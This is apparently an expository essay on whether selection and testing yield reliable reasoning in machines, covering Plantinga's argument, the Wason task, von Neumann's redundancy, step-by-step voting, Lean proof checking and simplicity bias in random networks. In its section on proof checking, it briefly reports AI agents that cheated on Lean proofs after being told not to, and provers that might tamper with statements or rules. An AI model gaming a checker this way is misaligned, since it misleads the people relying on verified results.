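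They also find a mistake in the inference from "selection depends only on behaviour" to "true beliefs are no more likely to evolve than false ones". If we already know a storm is approaching, a low barometer reading doesn't make rain any more likely, but barometers are still useful for predicting rain. Similarly, true beliefs may have no further advantage among sets of beliefs that all produce adaptive behaviour, but they could still evolve more often if they are more likely to produce such behaviour.

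This reply also applies to tested machines, but the four-input example shows its limits. Parity is certain to pass the eight tests, while a rule drawn at random from all 65,536 passes with probability 1/256, so soundness greatly improves a rule's chance of passing. Yet 255 of the 256 rules that pass are wrong on at least one untested input, because so many of the original rules were wrong. How likely a sound procedure is to be selected depends on which procedures the search can produce and how often it produces them.

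Fitelson and Sober reply that a low probability of R given N and E need not lead to doubt about R, because people who accept N and E may have other reasons to believe R. An unknown probability gives even less reason to doubt R. Few people could say how probable special relativity is given that birds fly, and this is no reason to doubt special relativity. Lee (2009), in *Does Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism work?*, also denies that an unknown probability is enough to give the naturalist a lasting reason to doubt R.

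They also think that doubting R does not justify doubting everything. R is the claim that the great majority of beliefs are true. Someone could give up the claim that at least 90% of human beliefs are true and still hold that at least half are.

Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, concentrate on the first step, particularly the idea that false beliefs guide action just as well as true ones. Plantinga notes that many organisms survive without any beliefs. Boudry and Vlerick reply that most organisms also survive without wings, but birds have come to depend on theirs. Similarly, once a species relies on beliefs to guide its actions, badly wrong ones reduce its chances of survival. A man who believes that a mushroom is safe will eat it whether or not he is right, but whether he survives depends on whether the belief is true.

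They also think Plantinga treats the content of a belief as a label that anyone could attach to any brain state. Swapping the labels on a calculator's 3 and 4 keys would not change what the keys do or which number each one really stands for. Similarly, if a brain state regularly sends a thirsty person five miles south, it probably isn't the belief that there is water five miles north.

Boudry and Vlerick also reject the inference from unreliable faculties to an unreliable theory of evolution. They call it a "foundationalist fallacy" to assume that slightly unreliable faculties cannot produce reliable knowledge. Generations of people developed the theory by using instruments and mathematics and correcting one another, and it contradicts the intuitive idea that each species has a fixed essence.

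The mushroom example works because the error leads to poisoning. Selection may not favour accuracy when the payoff depends on something other than the truth. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model in which strategies tuned to the payoff generally beat strategies tuned to representing the world accurately. Suppose both too little and too much of some food are harmful. An animal that can register only two values does better to register "right amount" and "wrong amount" than "little" and "much". But this advantage depends on the payoff staying the same. If the animal also needed to know how much food to carry home, the accurate signal, "little" or "much", could be more useful. Varied tasks therefore favour accuracy, and supporters of training by results make the same argument about varied training problems.

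Plantinga and his critics Fitelson and Sober disagree less about abstract reasoning than about everyday beliefs that affect survival. Plantinga allows that adaptive behaviour might make beliefs about survival reliable, but remarks that only "the occasional assistant professor of logic" needs to prove Gödel's theorems to survive. Fitelson and Sober agree that evolved minds may work well on simple perception and badly on theory, though they add that the same rule of inference might serve for both avoiding tigers and doing quantum physics. Their replies considerably weaken the claim of self-defeat, but not the more modest claim that selection is good evidence of reliability only on the kinds of case where errors were frequent and serious enough to affect selection.

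### Judging a machine from outside

Plantinga's imaginary laboratory is no help because the person under examination has to judge the result. Someone who wants to know whether a trained network can add is in a much better position, because she can check it without trusting it. She can compare its answers with a calculator's, test it on sums unlike those in its training, and alter its internal parts to see what changes. Doubt about all human faculties would undermine her checks too, but it would undermine all other knowledge equally.

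The self-defeating part of Plantinga's argument therefore doesn't apply to machines, though his starting point does. A smaller version of his circularity problem can also arise if a model is the only judge of its own reasoning. Plantinga quotes Thomas Reid, who said it would be ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him.

### Four cards

Humans are the best-studied reasoners that selection has produced. In 1966, the British psychologist Peter Wason devised a simple test of their logic, now known as the Wason selection task. In a typical version, participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants have to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

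The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K and the 4 don't need turning because the rule allows any number behind a consonant and any letter behind an even number. Usually about 10% of people or fewer solve abstract versions like this one. In early experiments by Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird with 128 people, 4% chose the right pair, 46% chose the equivalent of E and 4, and 33% chose E alone.

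People do much better with some social rules than with abstract ones. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine being police officers enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Four cards, each standing for a person, showed "beer", "Coke", "22" and "16". About three-quarters of the students correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, but hardly any solved an abstract version. On the usual reading, both versions have the same form, "if P then Q", and the same answer, P and not-Q.

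Psychologists disagree about the reason. Leda Cosmides argued in 1989 that natural selection gave people a specialised ability to detect cheats, or those who take a benefit without meeting its condition. People in her experiments did well even with unfamiliar social rules. When she reversed the wording so that the logically correct cards no longer picked out cheats, most people still chose the cards that would expose them. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had earlier proposed that people use general patterns for reasoning about permission and obligation, which they learn from everyday life. Dan Sperber and his co-authors showed that people also do well with some rules that don't involve cheating, if the wording draws attention to the combination that would break the rule.

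Others doubt that the abstract version measures a failure of logic. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that choosing E and 4 is a sensible way to gather evidence if vowels and even numbers are rare, as the things mentioned in everyday generalisations tend to be. Also, the students with the beer cards took the rule as given and looked for people who broke it, whereas those given the abstract version had to work out whether the rule itself was true. Part of the gap in scores could come from this difference.

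If Cosmides is right, the task is a clear example of selection producing a procedure that agrees with logic in the cases that mattered to survival and departs from it in others. But the scores alone can't establish an evolutionary origin, since everyone also grows up with rules and people who break them. The task does show that success on one version of a problem is poor evidence of success on another with the same logical form. It doesn't measure how often people reason badly in general, because it became famous for being hard. Many people who fail it can still learn the general rule when someone explains it, so the shortcuts people start with don't permanently limit how well they can reason.

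### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati's account of language models belongs to the same tradition. He told Quanta Magazine that his working hypothesis is "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. A model's training data contain an enormous amount of written reasoning. On his account, the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, becomes part of the text it uses to predict what comes next. This makes the model more likely to produce suitable reasoning-like passages and, often, a correct answer.

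He compares this to muttering words to jog one's memory. The words may help without being steps in an argument. This would fit experiments in which models did well even when their intermediate text was wrong or meaningless. He also thinks a model can follow a procedure for only a limited number of steps, a limit called the inference horizon. He believes this limit explains the results of a 2025 study by Apple researchers, in which reasoning models failed completely on puzzles above a certain difficulty. Newer models appear to manage more steps, though the improvement is uneven.

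That evidence doesn't single out retrieval, because a machine that used the right procedure but slipped once in a hundred steps would also fail on most sufficiently long problems. Solutions to open research problems count against any simple form of retrieval, because there was no finished solution to retrieve. Kambhampati can answer that the model combined known steps in a new way, but mathematicians often do that too. The more freely the model can recombine what it has absorbed, the less retrieval differs from reasoning. The hypothesis is testable only if its supporters specify which problems a retriever would fail and a reasoner would solve. Outsiders also have limited means of testing it on the leading models, because the companies keep the models' inner workings and original chains of thought private.

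Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, considers what follows if models are right for the wrong reasons. Her research found models using surface-level shortcuts to solve visual puzzles meant to test abstract reasoning. She does not think this makes such models useless. Biologists use AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because its predictions seem to work, even though nobody understands the statistical associations it relies on. But she wants right answers to come from right reasons so that people can trust them, including in fields where nobody can easily check them.

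Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Bubeck thinks it more productive to ask what the models can do than to object to how they do it. His position is reasonable for a mathematical proof that experts will check line by line, but harder to accept for a legal or medical judgement that someone must act on before anyone can find out whether it was right.

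## The view that checking and redundancy supply the reliability

Experts who check a proof line by line don't need to trust whoever wrote it. People who hold the third view apply this idea to machines. A system that includes an error-prone machine can still be reliable if its other parts catch the machine's mistakes. If this view is right, it matters more whether those parts can catch the kinds of mistakes the machine makes than whether selection has produced a sound reasoner or a good imitation of one.

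### Reliable machines from faulty parts

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how far redundancy can reduce errors in logic circuits in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956. In his model, every part gives the wrong output with a fixed probability ε each time it operates, independently of everything else. He wanted to know whether a machine built from such parts could have an error rate as low as desired.

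Without correction, errors accumulate until the output is useless. Suppose a one-bit memory keeps its value by feeding its output back into its input, and each cycle has a 1% chance of flipping the bit. After 100 cycles the bit is right about 57% of the time, and after a few hundred it is little better than a coin toss. More generally, Gács (1986) points out that information stored anywhere in a faulty machine decays, so the machine has to maintain it actively.

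Von Neumann's basic remedy was the majority organ, a component that takes three inputs and outputs the value that at least two of them share. An engineer builds three copies of a machine, gives them the same inputs and connects their outputs to a majority organ. If each copy errs independently 10% of the time, exactly two are wrong in 2.7% of cases and all three in 0.1%, so the majority is wrong in 2.8%. With five copies, the majority is wrong in about 0.9%.

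The majority organ can fail too. If the copies err with probability η and the organ with probability ε, the error rate of the output is at most ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). With η at 10% and ε at 1%, that is 3.7%. Von Neumann applied the formula repeatedly, to model a deep circuit, and found that the error settles at a stable low level only if ε is below 1/6. An organ that fails 8% of the time holds the error at just over 10%. If ε is 1/6 or above, the error drifts towards 50% however good the inputs were.

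The limit of 1/6 applies to the favourable case where all three inputs should agree. The parts that do the computing have inputs that should differ, and their errors add up instead of cancelling. Because of this, von Neumann's first complete proof required ε below 0.73%. His construction also tripled the number of parts with each additional layer, so a calculation 160 layers deep would have needed about 2 × 10^76 parts, which he estimated was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

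Two later papers, both called *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found exact limits on the probability of gate failure for circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Hajek and Weller (1991) proved that the limit is 1/6 for gates with three inputs, if every gate fails with the same, precisely known probability. Evans and Pippenger (1998) found that the limit for two-input NAND gates is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. Reliable computation is possible below these limits, though it may take an enormous number of gates.

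Von Neumann's more practical scheme, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of thousands. A bundle stands for 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, and for 0 if at most 7% do, while anything in between counts as a malfunction. Each gate becomes a bank of gates that combines the wires of two bundles in pairs. Restoring stages then push the output back towards the nearer extreme. If a majority organ reads three randomly chosen wires from a bundle in which 10% are wrong, it will be wrong 2.8% of the time, so a bank of these organs produces a cleaner bundle. The final answer is also carried on a bundle, so no single last part limits its accuracy.

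Using NAND gates, von Neumann calculated that multiplexing works if each gate's chance of failing is below 1.07%. At 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in roughly 3% of operations, and one of 10,000 in a few operations out of ten billion. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Von Neumann thought bundles of this size were impractical with the technology of the time, but not obviously too large for a brain. Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of the theory of neural networks, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with these results because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

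### Voting on every step

A chain of reasoning accumulates errors much as the one-bit memory does. If each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time and nothing corrects the mistakes, the whole chain is right 37% of the time. Running three such chains and taking the majority answer lowers this to 30%, because each chain is wrong more often than right. Taking a majority of three votes on every step instead cuts the error per step to 0.03%, and the chain succeeds 97% of the time. Von Neumann's circuits needed restoring stages throughout for the same reason.

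Three votes are more than an easy step needs and may be too few for a hard one. An alternative is to keep collecting answers until one leads by k votes. With k = 2, voting stops after the first two answers if they match and continues if they differ.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others. Swapping every vote in a sequence that ends with the right answer k votes ahead gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so it is also the ratio of the probability of a right decision to that of a wrong one. The probability of a wrong decision is therefore 1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

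If p is 0.99, right votes outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, and each extra vote in the lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. The table shows this for a task of 1,048,575 steps, all of which must be right.

| Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
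| 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

One more vote per step changes the likely outcome from failure to near-certain success, but only if p, the chance that each vote is right, is above one half. If p is 40%, raising the required lead from three votes to four lowers the chance of getting the right answer from 23% to 16%.

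### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this voting rule on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, the 1,048,575 shown in the table. In the Apple researchers' tests, models that had to write out the whole solution usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero as more disks were added.

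For each move, Meyerson and colleagues started a fresh run of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without the special training that reasoning models get. They gave it the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it had to return the next move and the resulting position. Ordinary software collected answers for each move until one led by three votes, then passed that answer on to the next run.

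They had first estimated the model's error rate on a random sample of moves and used the formula to choose k. A lead of three gives a 95% chance of finishing without a mistake if the model errs on fewer than about one move in 270. They also discarded any response that was unusually long or broke the required format, having noticed that both were signs of muddled reasoning. Short responses were wrong about one time in a thousand, while those longer than roughly 700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) were wrong about one time in ten.

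The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. At one error per thousand moves, an uncorrected run would have contained about a thousand errors, so this result is strong evidence that voting at each step suppressed the model's errors. A single success can't establish how often the system would fail at the whole task.

People supplied most of the procedure. The strategy in the instructions has two rules: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve it. These rules solve the puzzle for an even number of disks, and a short conventional program could follow them without a language model. People also decided what counted as a step and what information each run received. Voting was not the only check, because the software also rejected any position in which a disk was missing or appeared twice.

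Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish execution, which means carrying out a known plan, from insight, which means finding one, and they set out to test execution. They mention that models often suggest the same strategy when not given one. In a preliminary experiment, they also let the models decide how to break up multiplication problems and vote on the proposed divisions as well as the answers. As k increased, accuracy reached 100% for pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% for pairs of six-digit numbers. Most problems outside arithmetic and puzzles don't divide as neatly into small steps with comparable answers, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open which ones can be divided this way.

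### When the voters share a mistake

The arithmetic of voting assumes that the voters err independently. Von Neumann called his version of this assumption unrealistic, because a part's chance of failure may depend on its inputs, its history and its surroundings. Reasoners with the same training have even more in common than such parts, so they may all misread the same question in the same way.

Suppose three machines each err on 10 questions in 100. On two of the 100, the wording leads all three to the same wrong answer. On the other 98, each machine makes 8 mistakes independently of the others. The majority is then wrong 3.9% of the time, compared with 2.8% if all the errors were independent. Eleven such machines bring the rate down to 2.01%, but adding more can't bring it below 2%, because voting can't remove the shared mistakes.

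Even if all the voters shared a mistake on only one step in a million, a task of 1,048,575 steps would succeed at most 35% of the time, whatever the value of k.

The Towers of Hanoi experiment came close to this kind of failure at step 10,241, which took 18 votes to decide. The software wrote each stack as a list from bottom to top. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read one list from the wrong end, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk when it was at the bottom, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Some of these answers added disk 13 to one end of the list and some to the other, so the votes for the same wrong move were split between two answers. If they had all added it to the same end, those votes would have counted together against the right answer.

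That step was extreme, but other results also pointed to shared errors. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, two runs of the model never erred on the same move. If errors were independent, the first two votes on the full task should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the researchers included very long responses, and higher still when they repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. Discarding suspicious responses removed some of these double errors, and Meyerson and colleagues think it may be essential for long tasks.

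Machines found by selection are especially likely to share errors, because the same shortcuts pass the same tests. Nearly all of Price and colleagues' adders failed at about the same carry length, so the few sound ones would be heavily outvoted on a sum with a 20-digit carry. If a search keeps finding small circuits that compute parity but ignore the input D, a thousand of them will agree on the wrong answer whenever D is true.

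The usual remedy is to make the voters differ by rewording the question, using models from different companies or randomly perturbing one model's weights. This helps if it removes the cause of the shared mistake. Models from different companies may still have learned from much of the same text and faced similar tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent voters. A shared mistake also can't be detected from the votes alone, because the voters can be unanimous whether they are right or wrong.

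### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

A proof assistant avoids the problem of shared errors because it checks each step of a proof against fixed rules, rather than relying on agreement among several reasoners. In a program such as Lean, a mathematician writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. Under one common rule, if "P" and "if P then Q" are already established, the next line may be "Q". The program can confirm that a line has this form by comparing symbols, whatever P and Q are about. If every line passes, the theorem follows from the starting assumptions.

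The checker can be small and fixed because, as with factorising, it only has to check an answer, not find one. It works the same way whether the proof came from a mathematician, a language model or a random process. Even if a thousand provers agree on the same faulty proof, the checker still rejects it. A prover that succeeds only once in a thousand attempts uses more computing time but doesn't cause false theorems to be accepted.

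The checker has to be extremely strict for this to work. If it wrongly accepted one bad proof in 10,000, and a prover produced 999 bad proofs for every good one, about 9% of the accepted theorems would be false. Training could make this worse, because it would reward any trick that got past the checker. The Next Web reports that Google DeepMind ran 100 AI agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean and found that 14% cheated after being told not to. Users therefore have to check the proof and also keep the prover from tampering with the statement or the rules.

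Several AI systems, including Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, now combine an untrusted prover with the proof assistant Lean. Quanta Magazine cites AlphaProof Nexus as an example of AI whose success depends partly on ordinary software that guides and verifies its output. When asked in the same essay whether OpenAI's model had used Lean to solve a famous geometry problem in May 2026, Bubeck replied that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". But mathematicians do rely on colleagues and referees to find their mistakes, and a proof assistant does part of that work.

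OpenAI has since used Lean to check its own models' proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the company published 249 pages in August with ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a formal proof. In a description quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI says that the model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Its agents found the argument in about 88 hours, and writing and verifying the Lean version took another 17. Quanta Magazine reported that the formal check gave mathematicians confidence in the solution, though the result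 needed further scrutiny.

Proofs without a formal version are harder to trust. In February 2026, OpenAI released attempts at all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research-level questions from leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such attempts are hard to verify without expert review. After experts had commented, OpenAI considered at least five likely to be correct. It also accepted that one attempt it had been confident in was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

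### What a formal proof leaves open

Lean certifies the formal statement, which may not match what its author meant. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writing it in Lean mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The statement then has a one-line proof, since any even number n is 1 + (n − 1) and both terms are odd. Lean would rightly accept this proof, but it would not prove Goldbach's conjecture.

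Somebody who understands the subject therefore has to read the definitions, assumptions and final statement. This is usually far less work than reading the whole proof, but it is the most important part to check when the model also wrote the formal statement. Announcements can also overstate the theorem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published proof and its Lean version made a narrower claim than the company had first announced.

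A formal proof also doesn't show that a result is new or important. Scientific American reported that the key step in one result by OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019, so the result was less original than it had first seemed. And a formal proof covers only one theorem. Showing that the model's next argument will be sound would require a proof about the network itself.

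### The manuscripts of October 2026

OpenAI's largest release so far tests how well checking works on large numbers of results. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chat service.

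About 42% of the main results in the collection have a formal version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI has promised to add more formal versions and has warned that some of the results without one could contain errors. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told the website Retraction Watch that about half the results were released without full verification.

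Errors came to light within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. The mistake invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit.

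Mathematicians have yet to confirm the major claims in the remaining 719 manuscripts. These claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on how to publish the work but has not endorsed the findings.

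The three withdrawals don't give an error rate, because nobody has yet checked the whole collection and OpenAI chose which results to publish. They do show why it matters how a proof is checked. Writing a complete formal proof would expose a wrong sign that breaks the argument, but in an ordinary manuscript the error remains until a reader notices it. Most of the work of making the results without a Lean version reliable is still to be done, because the model can write much faster than specialists can read.

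### Outside formal mathematics

Few questions outside mathematics have a formal statement that a program could check. Programmers can run a model's code on tests, but the tests cover only some of the possible inputs. A legal argument depends on what a word means in a particular contract and on which witness is telling the truth. A proof assistant could confirm that the conclusion follows from the stated facts, but not that those facts are correct or complete.

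A doctor can check a model's diagnosis against laboratory results, and sometimes a test settles the matter. Often no test does, and the available check is a second opinion from another doctor or model. A second opinion is a vote, so its value depends on how likely the two advisers are to make the same mistake about the same patient.

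## What a randomly assembled circuit is likely to compute

The chance that two machines share a mistake depends partly on which rules the search tends to produce before testing. Random circuits compute some rules far more often than others. If they computed every possible rule equally often, two machines that had passed the same tests would agree on an untested yes-or-no case only half the time.

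### Counting functions and circuits

There are 2^32 Boolean functions of five inputs, or about 4.3 billion. If a random circuit were equally likely to compute any of them, a computer drawing a million circuits a second would need a little over an hour on average to find a particular one, such as parity. With a sixth input, the average wait would be nearly 600,000 years.

Most of these functions also need very large circuits. Claude Shannon proved this in 1949 by comparing the number of functions with the number of small circuits. He was writing about circuits of switches, but the comparison also works for NAND gates. There are 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 inputs. In a circuit of 30,000 NAND gates, each gate can read from at most 30,020 places, which allows fewer than 2^893,000 different circuits. Even if each circuit computed a different function, they would cover less than one function in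 2^155,000.

Almost every function of 20 inputs needs more than 30,000 gates. Parity needs at most 76, because a chain of 19 exclusive-ors, each made of four gates, computes it. Rules that people can state in a sentence are extremely rare among all possible functions, so a machine that picked a function uniformly at random would almost never compute one.

### Three random gates

A randomly assembled circuit is more likely to compute some functions than others, even when every part is chosen with equal odds. In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, Fink (2026) calculated the exact probabilities for one family of circuits. In a small example, two lower gates each read the inputs A and B, and a top gate reads their outputs. Each gate is equally likely to be any of the 16 two-input functions, so there are 16^3 = 4,096 possible combinations of gates. If the lower gates are OR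 and NAND and the top gate is AND, the circuit computes exclusive-or. If the top gate is OR instead, the circuit always outputs 1.

A randomly chosen gate is equally likely to output 0 or 1 in any row of its truth table. For each combination of A and B, the two lower gates therefore produce a random pair of digits, which selects one of the top gate's four rows at random. The selections for the four combinations are independent. If the top gate outputs 1 in w of its rows, the circuit outputs 1 for any given combination with probability w/4, and for all four with probability (w/4)^4.

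The table adds up the results for three of the 16 functions.

| Rows in which the top gate outputs 1 | Gates of this kind | Chance that a given row of the circuit is 1 | Circuits that are always true | Circuits that compute A AND B | Circuits that compute exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 4 | 108 | 36 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/2 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 3 | 4 | 3/4 | 324 | 12 | 36 |
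| 4 | 1 | 1 | 256 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | | 680 | 216 | 168 |
| Share of 4,096 | | | 16.6% | 5.3% | 4.1% |

If all the functions were equally likely, each would have a 6.25% share. Always-false is as common as always-true, so a third of these circuits give the same output whatever their inputs. The eight functions with one or three true rows, such as AND and OR, get 216 circuits each. The six with two true rows, which are exclusive-or, its opposite, and the four that copy or invert a single input, get 168 each.

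### Adding layers

The general version of Fink's machine has k inputs and k gates in each layer except the top, which has one. Every gate reads everything in the layer below. Adding another layer of random gates at the bottom repeats the earlier step, with 2^k truth-table rows instead of four. If the function so far is true in w rows, each row of the new function is true with probability w/2^k.

Biologists use the same formula for genetic drift, in which chance alone eventually spreads one variant of a gene through a whole population or eliminates it. A constant function is a similar end point, because once every row has the same value, no further random layer can change it. With two inputs and three layers, each constant has a share of 24.9% and exclusive-or has 3.0%. With four layers, the shares are 31.2% and 2.3%. As the number of layers grows, each constant's share approaches one half.

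Among non-constant functions, lopsided ones also become more likely relative to balanced ones as layers are added. With three inputs and three layers, a function with a single true row, such as the AND of all three inputs, has a 1.1% chance, while three-input parity, which is true in four of its eight rows, has a 0.21% chance. Each would have a 0.39% chance if all functions were equally likely. This shift happens faster than the shift toward constants, so lopsided functions are common over a range of depths before constants dominate. Fink calculates that this range ends at a critical depth proportional to 2^k, where k is the number of inputs, or roughly 32 layers for five inputs.

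Near that depth, he approximates the odds by treating every possible number of true rows as equally likely. For five inputs there are 33 possible numbers, from 0 to 32. A particular function with one true row, such as the AND of all five inputs, then has a chance of about 1/33 × 1/32, or one in 1,056. Parity has 16 true rows, as do about 601 million other functions, so its chance is about one in 20 billion. AND is therefore about four million times as likely as it would be if every function were equally likely, and parity is nearly five times less likely.

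Fink's first paper describes the favoured functions as simple, but his measure of simplicity depends only on the number of true rows. By this measure, exclusive-or is no more complex than copying input A, which needs no gates, and parity is as complex as a table with the same number of true rows scattered at random. The measure works for his machines because fully random gates scramble the rows and destroy any pattern among them. In a June 2026 version, *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine*, Fink calls the favoured functions "preferred" and leaves the question of their simplicity to another paper.

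### Neural networks with random weights

Each unit in a neural network adds up weighted inputs and responds differently to different patterns. Researchers can study how this affects what a network computes by setting its weights at random and recording the resulting function.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) randomly sampled small networks with seven true/false inputs. The networks were built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive total unchanged and output 0 otherwise. Some functions came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not happen even in ten billion draws if all of the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 possible functions were equally likely. The researchers wrote each function's truth table as a string of 128 digits and measured its complexity by how far a compression method could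 shorten the string. All the frequent functions had highly compressible tables, and a function's chance of appearing fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

Being easy to describe isn't enough to make a function likely. In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) proved that very wide random networks tend to compute functions that are insensitive to changes in the input. For ReLU networks with 1,000 input bits, their formula gives an average distance of at least about five bits between an input and the nearest one with a different answer. Their simulations suggest that flipping bits at random typically changes the answer only after about a third of them have been flipped. For a function chosen with equal odds from all possible functions, the corresponding numbers are one bit and two bits.

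Parity is an exception to the general claim that simple functions are likely. A short program can compute it, but its value changes whenever a single input bit changes. De Palma and his co-authors conclude that the probability that a random network computes parity is exponentially small in the number of inputs. Reasoning is often just as sensitive, because adding or removing a single "not" can change the conclusion.

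*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) later measured how much the preference for simple functions helps a trained network. The researchers used ten-layer networks and could weaken this preference by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 rows of a seven-input truth table and tested it on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training rows, and a learner that chose among them with equal odds did no better than guessing. Networks with the normal preference made far fewer errors than those with the weakened one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

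Each extra bit of description roughly doubles the number of functions available. In the networks with the normal bias, each extra bit also roughly halved the chance of any one function, so a random network was about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. In the networks with the weakened bias, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But complex functions outnumbered them by an even larger factor, so a random network was still more likely to compute a complex function, and training couldn't make up the difference.

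These networks are tiny, and the researchers think much of the recent progress in large language models comes from preferences that training adds. But they found similar patterns in somewhat larger networks trained to classify images.

### A bias that depends on the parts

Whether a neural network is biased towards simple functions depends on its components. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) compared random networks built from different components. ReLU networks computed simple functions, ones that vary slowly with the input, at every depth and weight size tested. In networks whose units apply a sine or a similar curve, complexity rose sharply with more layers or larger weights. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer, both pushed networks towards simple functions.

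Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between slowly and rapidly varying functions. With random weights, its outputs looked like static on a television screen. Training could fit it to data, but it was practically useless on new cases. They suggest that ReLUs and the other components became popular because designers kept whatever worked on real data. If so, the bias that random networks show before any training is partly the result of people's search for components that worked.

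The same bias prevented networks from learning some exact rules. In three versions of one task, the input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the right answer depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. With smaller divisors, the answer changes more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks fit the training examples perfectly in all three versions, but got new examples right only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other kinds of unit learned all three versions after the researchers adjusted them to prefer more complex functions.

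### Random interiors with trained ends

A network with a random interior can also learn a task if training adjusts how information enters and leaves. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) tested this on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer uses a table called an embedding to convert each token into a list of numbers. Layers of units transform these lists, and a second table converts the result into scores for each possible next token. Zhong and Andreas trained both tables but left the layers between them at their random starting values.

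The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs on four tasks. Width is the length of the list of numbers the network keeps for each token.

| Task | Random interior, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Random interior, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 199 | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
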